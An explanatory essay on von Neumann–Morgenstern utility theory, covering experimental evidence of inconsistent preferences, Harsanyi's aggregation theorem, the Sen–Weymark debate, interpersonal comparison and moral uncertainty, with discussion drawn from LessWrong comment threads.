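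The same difficulty arises without wizards. Schwarz notes in *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* that the method may require you to choose between peace in Syria and a lottery whose possible prizes are peace in Syria and being able to play the piano. Anyone who really faced that choice would have to revise their beliefs about how the world works, and their answer would reflect the revised beliefs. Gambles over exotic outcomes therefore have to be imaginary and judged by your present beliefs.

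### Measuring the same preference twice

Researchers can test the method with money or health, and there are two common ways to ask the question. In the probability method, the researcher fixes a guaranteed outcome and you name the chance of the better prize that makes a lottery equally good. In the certainty method, the researcher fixes the chance and you name the guaranteed outcome. Someone who says that $40 is as good as a 50% chance of $100 should answer "50%" when asked later what chance of $100 is as good as $40.

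Hershey and Schoemaker (1985), in *Probability Versus Certainty Equivalence Methods in Utility Measurement*, put linked questions of this kind to the same people in both orders. The answers were seriously inconsistent in all four experiments. Theories in which people distort probabilities, such as Buchak's, don't explain this, because they also require the two answers to match. Hershey and Schoemaker attribute the inconsistency to people treating a fixed certain amount as a reference point. If people think of the $40 as already theirs, the lottery looks like a chance to gain $60 or lose $40, and those who dislike losses demand better odds.

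*Resolving Inconsistencies in Utility Measurement under Risk* (Bleichrodt, Abellan-Perpiñan and colleagues, 2005) reports a similar test on health with 65 economics students in Murcia, in sessions at least a week apart. One of the health conditions, state A, involved moderate pain and anxiety and some trouble walking and washing. In the first session, the students compared 38 years in state A with a gamble between 38 years in full health and death. The median student was indifferent when the chance of full health was 72%, so 38 years in state A has a utility of 0.72 on a scale where death is 0 and 38 years in full health is 1.

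In the second session, the students saw the gamble again, with the probabilities they had given, and said how many years in state A for certain would be as good. To be consistent, they should have given the original period of 38 years, but the median answer was 42. When the original period was 13 years, the median was 17. This is a problem for transitivity. If 38 and 42 years in state A are both as good as the same gamble, they should be as good as each other, but the students preferred longer lives to shorter ones.

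A later session tested Independence. The students were given a 35% chance of 38 years in state A and a 65% chance of death, and said what chance of 38 healthy years would be equally good. Someone for whom state A has a utility of 0.72 should answer 0.35 × 0.72, or about 25%. The median answer was 17%, which implies a utility of 0.17/0.35, or about 0.49.

The lower figure comes from comparing two lotteries, and the higher one from comparing a lottery with a certainty. Andreoni and Sprenger (2011), in *Uncertainty Equivalents*, also found that expected utility theory fails near certainty for about 40% of people, though it describes choices well elsewhere. Partly for this reason, McCord and de Neufville (1986), in *Lottery Equivalents*, had already proposed measuring utilities only by comparing lotteries with other lotteries. This is a difficulty for "Pinpointing Utility", because the sandwich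 is a certainty in both of the judgements that set up its scale.

Health economists have tried to correct the answers. Lipman, Brouwer and Attema (2019), in *QALYs without bias?*, compared the probability method, which they call the standard gamble, with the time trade-off, in which people say how many years in full health are as good as 20 years in poorer health. Among 97 students in Rotterdam, the mildest of three conditions averaged 0.75 by the gamble and 0.665 by the trade-off, and the worst averaged 0.518 and 0.39.

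This gap is weaker evidence against the axioms than the Murcia results, because the trade-off involves no lottery and gives a utility only if each year of life counts equally, which the axioms don't require. Lipman and colleagues measured how each student valued extra years, weighted losses and distorted probabilities, then used those measurements to adjust both sets of answers. After the adjustment, the utilities for the mildest condition were 0.506 and 0.492, and the differences were no longer statistically significant for any of the three conditions. The gap remained when they fitted standard formulas to the students' attitudes instead of using the measured values directly.

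The utility of that condition may not be 0.5, though. On nyan_sandwich's account, a utility describes the gambles a person would take. Someone with a utility of 0.5 for the condition would accept a gamble with a 60% chance of full health and a 40% chance of death, but a student who named 75% as the point of indifference would refuse it. The corrected number may be a better guide to what the student wants, but we can't justify it by saying that it fits the student's choices.

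Some of the inconsistency could be noise. Suppose everyone slightly prefers the safer of two lotteries but makes fewer mistakes when choosing between them than when pricing them. Then 90% might choose the safer one while only 60% give it the higher price, even though nobody's preferences have changed. O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise*, worked out which pairs of percentages stable preferences could produce and checked them against 747 experiments. Even on their strictest assumptions, they could rule out stable preferences in only 20% of the 323 older experiments and 12% of the 424 newer ones.

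The newer experiments also recorded choices and valuations from the same people, which allows a more sensitive test. When O'Donoghue and colleagues linked each person's answers, they rejected stable preferences in about 80% of 84 groups of data. Their test assumes that both noise and differences between people follow a normal distribution, so some of the rejections may occur because that assumption is wrong. Choices showed more caution than valuations in about half of the groups and less in the others, so no single correction would remove the inconsistency. Noise can account for much of the older evidence, but probably not for all of the inconsistency within individuals.

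### Preferences that go in circles

Some people report inconsistent preferences even after careful thought. When nyan_sandwich asked for an example of a preference cycle, a commenter adapted a thought experiment well known on LessWrong, which asks whether it is worse for one person to be tortured for 50 years or for a vast number of people each to get a speck of dust in the eye. The commenter would rather have some number of people tortured for a given time than a thousand times as many tortured for one second less, and would also accept slightly more intense pain to spare a thousand times as many people. Yet the commenter would rather have any number of people suffer a momentary pain than one person tortured for 50 years.

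These preferences can't all fit one scale. Fifty years contain about 1.6 billion seconds, so about 1.6 billion steps lead from 50 years of torture for one person to a moment's pain for an enormous number of people. The commenter regards each step as a change for the worse. By transitivity, the torture is better than the moment's pain, but the commenter says it is worse. You can't even set up the zero–one scale, because you find the best option by comparing the options with one another, and here every option is worse than some other.

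The commenter was asked which option they would choose if all of them were available. They guessed the dust specks, but only because that option stands out, and they still thought the neighbouring option was better. They added that if they ever came to prefer the torture, it would be because abstract arguments against circular preferences had persuaded them, not because the choice struck them differently. Transitivity requires the commenter to give up at least one of these judgements, but it doesn't determine which.

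nyan_sandwich did not expect people's preferences to obey the axioms already. If they did, the author told one commenter, the whole exercise would be worthless. In April 2013, two months after "Pinpointing Utility", the author went further in a post called "We Don't Have a Utility Function". It distinguishes two things the phrase "my utility function" could mean. Your choices might be consistent enough for some utility function to fit them, or you might have an explicit function that you try to maximise, perhaps imperfectly. According to nyan_sandwich, neither is true of human beings, who have a jumble of intuitions and rules of thumb that conflict and change over time. The author's own example is freedom from authority, which had seemed a fundamental value two years earlier and had since given way to argument.

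One reader replied that everyone has a utility function, because something determines how each of us acts, whether or not we know what it is. This uses the term too loosely. Something also determines the choices of a person with circular preferences, but no numbers assigned to the outcomes can match that person's ranking. Another reader made the better point that someone could have a utility function and still violate the axioms, because working out the best action takes too long and they have to approximate. This is possible under the second of the post's two meanings, but it assumes that the person has already worked out what they want, and nyan_sandwich doubts that anyone has.

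If nyan_sandwich is right, the procedure with a datum and a unit helps people build a consistent set of preferences rather than discover numbers that already existed. It does this partly by exposing conflicts between their answers. For example, a student might find that their answers put state A at 0.72 in one session and 0.49 in another. The axioms require the student to change at least one answer, but any value from 0.49 to 0.72 would satisfy them.

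## Can numbers from two utility functions be compared or added?

Ann and Bob have to choose between two options, x and y. On Ann's scale, x has a utility of 1 and y has 0, while on Bob's, x has 0 and y has 0.6. The totals are 1 for x and 0.6 for y, so x looks better for the pair. But Bob's unit is arbitrary. If he doubles all his numbers, y's total rises to 1.2 and y looks better, although nobody's preferences have changed.

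According to *Pinpointing Utility*, VNM utility doesn't cover comparisons between people. The axioms describe one agent's preferences and give each outcome a single utility, not one per person. nyan_sandwich doesn't conclude that people should be selfish. If Ann cares about Bob, that is one of her preferences, and her utility function reflects it. She might prefer an outcome because Bob wants it, and her own preferences determine how much his wishes count. She doesn't have to use Bob's VNM utilities to take his wishes into account, and nyan_sandwich suspects that any moral theory that does use them is mistaken.

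### Harsanyi's theorem

The economist John Harsanyi thought that VNM utilities were exactly what a moral theory should add up. His aggregation theorem, from 1955, concerns a fixed group of people and makes three assumptions:

- For each person, the ranking of lotteries by how good they are for that person obeys the VNM axioms.
- The ranking of lotteries by how good they are overall also obeys the axioms.
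- If one lottery is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall. If it is also better for someone, it is better overall. (Economists call this the ex ante Pareto principle, because it applies before anyone knows how the lottery turns out.)

It follows that a weighted sum of the individuals' utilities represents the overall ranking:

W(x) = a₁ × u₁(x) + a₂ × u₂(x) + …

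where every weight is positive.

An example shows where the adding comes from. Suppose Ann and Bob might each win a holiday, and each has a utility of 1 for winning and 0 for losing, whatever happens to the other. One coin toss sends both of them or neither. Another sends exactly one of them. Both tosses give Ann an even chance of a holiday, and both give Bob an even chance, so the tosses are equally good for each of them. By the third assumption they are equally good overall. With "neither" at 0,

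0.5 × W(both) = 0.5 × W(Ann only) + 0.5 × W(Bob only)

so W(both) = W(Ann only) + W(Bob only). This is nyan_sandwich's test for adding sun and sandwiches, applied to people. A person's preferences may pass or fail that test, but the Pareto principle forces the overall ranking to pass it.

Harsanyi's theorem doesn't require Ann's holiday to count as much as Bob's. In the opening example, weights of 1 and 1 favour x and weights of 1 and 2 favour y, and both pairs satisfy all three assumptions. The theorem therefore doesn't determine whether Ann and Bob should choose x or y.

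The assumptions are also open to doubt. Someone who values equality may violate the Pareto principle by preferring the toss that sends both or neither, because Ann and Bob then end up equally well off. The economist Peter Diamond questioned the second assumption, independence, in 1967. If there is only one holiday, giving it to Ann may be as good as giving it to Bob, yet tossing a coin for it seems fairer, and so better, than either. That judgement violates independence, because a lottery between two equally good options can't be better than both. A defender can reply that a holiday won in a fair draw is a different outcome from one handed to a favourite. The same reply made sense of Maurice's circular travel plans, and it has the same drawback here.

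### Is VNM utility a measure of well-being?

Utilitarians say we should add up well-being. The economists Amartya Sen and John Weymark objected that Harsanyi had shown only how to add up VNM utilities, which may not be the same as well-being.

Suppose each person's VNM utility is the square root of their well-being. One policy gives Ann 100 units of well-being and Bob none, and another gives them 36 each. Total well-being is 100 under the first policy and 72 under the second, so a utilitarian picks the first. If we add their VNM utilities with equal weights, the totals are 10 and 12, so the second policy has the higher total. Both scales rank each person's outcomes in the same order. Only the VNM scale ranks gambles correctly when averaged across their possible outcomes, but Sen saw no reason why a measure of well-being must have that property. Harsanyi replied that evaluating policies with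 VNM utilities while refusing to call them welfare was an "elaborate and cumbersome camouflage operation".

Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, takes Harsanyi's side. She argues that Sen and Weymark treat "well-being" as the name of a definite quantity, when it probably didn't name one. She compares this to calling one cubic package "twice as big" as another. Everyone agrees which cube is bigger, but "twice as big" could mean twice the width, twice the area of a face or twice the volume, and ordinary usage doesn't settle which. Similarly, the early utilitarians could say that one life was better than another without a settled idea of how much better. If so, Harsanyi was free to choose a precise meaning and then find out whether utilitarianism was true under it. In the square-root example, there would be no fact about whether Ann has 100 units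 or 10.

This defence is weaker if someone can measure well-being without using gambles. Greaves discusses a proposal for people who think well-being is happiness. If happiness came in smallest possible steps, the difference between two states would be the number of steps between them. She considers it highly doubtful that happiness comes in such steps. But if it did, we could ask whether a policy that maximises steps is better than one that maximises VNM utility, and that would not be merely a question about words.

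Even if Greaves is right, Ann and Bob still can't add their numbers, because her defence concerns the size of the gaps within one person's life. She accepts the separate objection that Harsanyi's argument supports at most a weighted form of utilitarianism, because different people's preferences contain no standard for comparing their units.

In Harsanyi's second argument, an impartial observer chooses between x and y with an equal chance of turning out to be Ann or Bob. The observer has to compare being Ann under x with being Bob under y, and those comparisons determine the weights. But the comparisons are the observer's own preferences, so unless all observers must agree, the weights again depend on who is judging.

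### The same dispute in the comments

One reader of "Pinpointing Utility" cited the Nobel lecture in which Sen argues that judging outcomes for a whole society requires some comparisons between people, but that limited ones can be enough. The opening example illustrates how limited comparisons can be enough. If Ann's weight is 1, option x is better as long as Bob's weight is below 1/0.6, or about 1.67. Someone who is sure that Bob's unit counts for at most 1.5 times as much as Ann's can therefore choose x without knowing the exact weight. nyan_sandwich replied that such comparisons need a new concept, built from the ground up, and would be very surprised if that concept turned out to be VNM utility.

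Another reader brought up the debate between Harsanyi and Sen and an older LessWrong post. The post tried to derive average utilitarianism (the view that the best outcome has the highest average utility) from the VNM axioms by treating shares of a population like probabilities. nyan_sandwich rejected the derivation axiom by axiom. Completeness requires a ranking, but it's unclear whose. Independence would mean that adding the same extra people to two outcomes never changes which is better, and that isn't obvious. Populations also grow and shrink, whereas probabilities always add up to 1.

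The reader agreed that the derivation fails but seriously doubted only the independence axiom. They added that accepting all the axioms still wouldn't establish average utilitarianism, because of Sen's point. If VNM utility is like the square root of well-being, averaging it gives extra weight to people who are badly off.

By this stage nyan_sandwich wanted to separate decision theory completely from moral philosophy, with no shared concept of utility. A third commenter thought this went too far. When we average over possible outcomes, we assume that the value of one outcome doesn't depend on what else might have happened, and when we add over people, we assume that the value of one person's good fortune doesn't depend on how others fare. Both are independence assumptions, so the two fields share the question of which things we can value separately.

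The similarity between the holidays and the sandwiches shows that the commenter was right about the structure. But the assumption is safer for possibilities than for people. Only one outcome of a lottery happens, so its outcomes can't affect one another, while Ann and Bob live in the same world and can envy each other or be unequal. Probabilities also provide the weights for averaging over possibilities, whereas we have to choose the weights ourselves when adding over people.

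### What a shared zero–one scale assumes

One way to supply the missing weights is to put everyone on a zero–one scale, with each person's worst option at 0 and best at 1. This treats the gap between worst and best as equally important for everyone. Suppose Ann and Bob are choosing between two restaurants. The first would make Ann ill for a week, but Bob slightly prefers its puddings. The scale gives Bob's slight preference for the puddings the same weight as Ann's preference for avoiding a week of illness.

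The result can also depend on options that nobody would choose. In the opening example, the zero–one scale gives Ann 1 for x and 0 for y, and gives Bob 0 for x and 1 for y, so the totals are equal. Now add an option z, which Bob finds exactly as bad as x and which is at −9 on Ann's original scale. Her zero–one scale now runs from z to x, so x stays at 1 but y rises to 0.9. Bob's numbers for x and y don't change. The totals are now 1 for x, 1.9 for y and 0 for z, so y wins. Ann has less influence over the choice between x and y because she cares much more about avoiding z.

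*VNM expected utility theory*, an older LessWrong post, has a section headed "Sharing decision utility is sharing power, not welfare". That heading describes the zero–one scale well. The scale resembles a voting rule that gives people similar influence, which may be what a group wants, but it doesn't measure who has more at stake.

### Not knowing your own preferences

A single person faces the same problem if they are unsure which of several utility functions expresses what they want or ought to want. A reader asked whether you can average the candidate functions, weighted by how probable each one is. nyan_sandwich said no, because their numbers are on different scales, so for now you have to pick one function and hope for the best.

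Picking one function can lead to a bad choice. Suppose two equally probable candidates give three options utilities of 1, 0.9 and 0, and 0, 0.9 and 1. Whichever function you pick, you will choose the option that the other ranks last. The middle option is nearly the best under both, and it has the highest expected utility unless one function counts more than nine times as much as the other. Another commenter proposed keeping only options that are best under at least one candidate function, which would also eliminate the middle option.

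A better suggestion in the thread was to move the uncertainty into the outcomes. You consider two outcomes, being a whale and liking it, and being a whale and not liking it, instead of being unsure how good it is to be a whale. nyan_sandwich objected to the word "liking" but reported working out a similar solution with a friend, in which the facts about what is preferable become part of the outcome. That solution also needed the relative weights of the candidate functions.

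*Utility Quilting* (April 2013) develops this solution. It now appears on LessWrong without a name, but in the comments its author refers to "We Don't Have a Utility Function" as their own work, which identifies them as nyan_sandwich.

The post's example is a diner that serves only soup and bagels. There is a 30% chance that your teeth are sore, but you won't find out until you take the first bite. You prefer soup if they are sore and a bagel if they aren't. Each case has its own utility scale, on which the food you prefer gets 1 and the other gets 0.

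Before averaging, you need a scale weight for the second case. The post suggests 1/5, which means that having a bagel instead of soup with healthy teeth matters a fifth as much as having soup instead of a bagel with sore ones. Then

soup: 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0 = 0.30

bagel: 0.3 × 0 + 0.7 × 1/5 = 0.14

so you should order soup, even though your teeth are probably fine. With a weight of 1, the bagel would win by 0.7 to 0.3. The change comes at a weight of 3/7, or about 0.43.

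You can find your weight by asking yourself how likely sore teeth would have to be for you to switch meals. If the answer is one in six, the weight is 1/5. This is an ordinary choice between lotteries, and one utility function already covers both cases.

*Utility Quilting* then replaces the state of your teeth with rival moral theories. This step is bigger than it looks because most people know what a sore tooth feels like and how much they would give up to avoid it, but nobody has comparable experience of a moral theory being true.

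### Setting the weights

A longer draft appeared in July 2013. It also no longer shows its author's name, but it is probably the new version of "Utility Quilting" that nyan_sandwich had promised. Its example is a choice between a hamburger and a salad when you aren't sure whether eating meat is wrong.

The draft assumes that your preferences would agree with any theory you were certain of. The VNM theorem then implies that your overall utility function is a sum of the theories' functions, each multiplied by the theory's probability and by a scale weight. With n theories you need n − 1 weights, because you can set one to 1 and measure the others against it. Each of these weights corresponds to a judgement of indifference. For example, if you would give up the burger once the probability that meat is wrong went above 10%, the theory on which meat is wrong has nine times the weight of the theory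 on which it is permissible, since 0.1 × 9 = 0.9 × 1.

Each theory's scale also has an arbitrary zero, so in principle you need constants as well as weights. The constants make no difference as long as your actions can't change the probabilities of the theories, because they then add the same amount to every option. They do matter in the diner example if a painkiller would raise the chance of healthy teeth from 70% to 95%. With the painkiller, the best order is the bagel, which scores 0.95 × 1/5 = 0.19, less than the 0.30 for soup without it. The painkiller seems to be a mistake only because these scores omit how much better it is to have healthy teeth. If that is worth an extra 1 whatever you eat, the scores are 1.14 with the painkiller and 1.00 without.

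The assumption is reasonable for moral theories, since eating a hamburger doesn't change whether eating hamburgers is wrong. It is less reasonable for uncertainty about your own tastes, because people can acquire new ones.

The draft rejects calculating the weights from the utility functions themselves. One such rule rescales every function so that its variance, a measure of how widely its values are spread, equals 1. With only a burger and a salad on offer, this makes the gap between the meals the same size under both theories. Under this rule, you should eat the burger whenever meat is more likely than not to be acceptable. The rule therefore excludes sensible preferences, such as giving up the burger at a 10% risk of serious wrongdoing.

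A commenter defended the search for such rules because people often have several theories and some idea of how probable each is, but no idea how to compare their scales. The draft's author replied that any rule amounts to a set of judgements of indifference, and that you should accept it only if you agree with those judgements. On this view, any rule will do if you have no preference about the weights, but feeling uneasy about a rule's results shows that you do have one.

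### Karl's objection

People can be uncertain about the weights too. "Utility Quilting" recommends using the expected value of an uncertain weight, and the July draft makes the same suggestion more tentatively. A commenter called Karl showed that this doesn't work.

Suppose the second theory's weight is equally likely to be double the first's or half of it. If you fix the first weight at 1, the second is either 2 or 0.5, and averages 1.25. If you fix the second at 1, the first is either 0.5 or 2, and also averages 1.25. So the theory whose weight you didn't fix counts for more on average. If the theories are equally probable and recommend different lunches, your choice of which weight to fix at 1 determines which lunch you choose.

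But fixing the first weight at 1 assumes that the first theory's unit is worth the same in both cases, and fixing the second assumes the same about the second theory's unit. You would need a further standard to compare the two cases. Karl pointed out that this standard would be another set of weights, which you could also be uncertain about, and so on without end.

Someone suggested the geometric mean, which is the square root of 2 × 0.5, or 1, whichever weight you fix. The draft's author preferred to find out why the problem arose rather than adopt a formula just because it removed the symptom. The author conceded that Karl's objection was serious and later marked large parts of the draft as obsolete. In another exchange, the author agreed that starting from a set of utility functions with probabilities had been the wrong approach.

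Philosophers are still working on both difficulties. *Moral uncertainty*, an article on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists them as two important problems for the field. One is how to compare different theories' scales. The other is a regress like Karl's, in which you are uncertain about moral theories, then about how to handle that uncertainty, and so on.

MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, recommend maximising expected value when the theories share a scale. For theories that have measurable gaps but no common scale, they defend the variance rule that the July draft rejected, because it gives each theory equal influence. The draft also allowed a rule of this kind for people with no view about the weights, so the disagreement is over how often anyone is in that position.

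Another approach treats the theories as parties to a negotiation. In one version, you multiply the theories' gains over some fallback option instead of adding them. Doubling one theory's numbers then doubles every product without changing the ranking, so you don't need scale weights. In the earlier example with three options, if the fallback is worth 0 on both scales, the middle option scores 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and the other two score 0. But you have to choose the fallback, and your choice can change the result.

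Bargaining also limits the influence of theories with enormous stakes. If you add utilities instead, and one theory has a million times the weight of its rival, a probability of just over one in a million is enough for that theory to determine even small choices, such as what you have for lunch.
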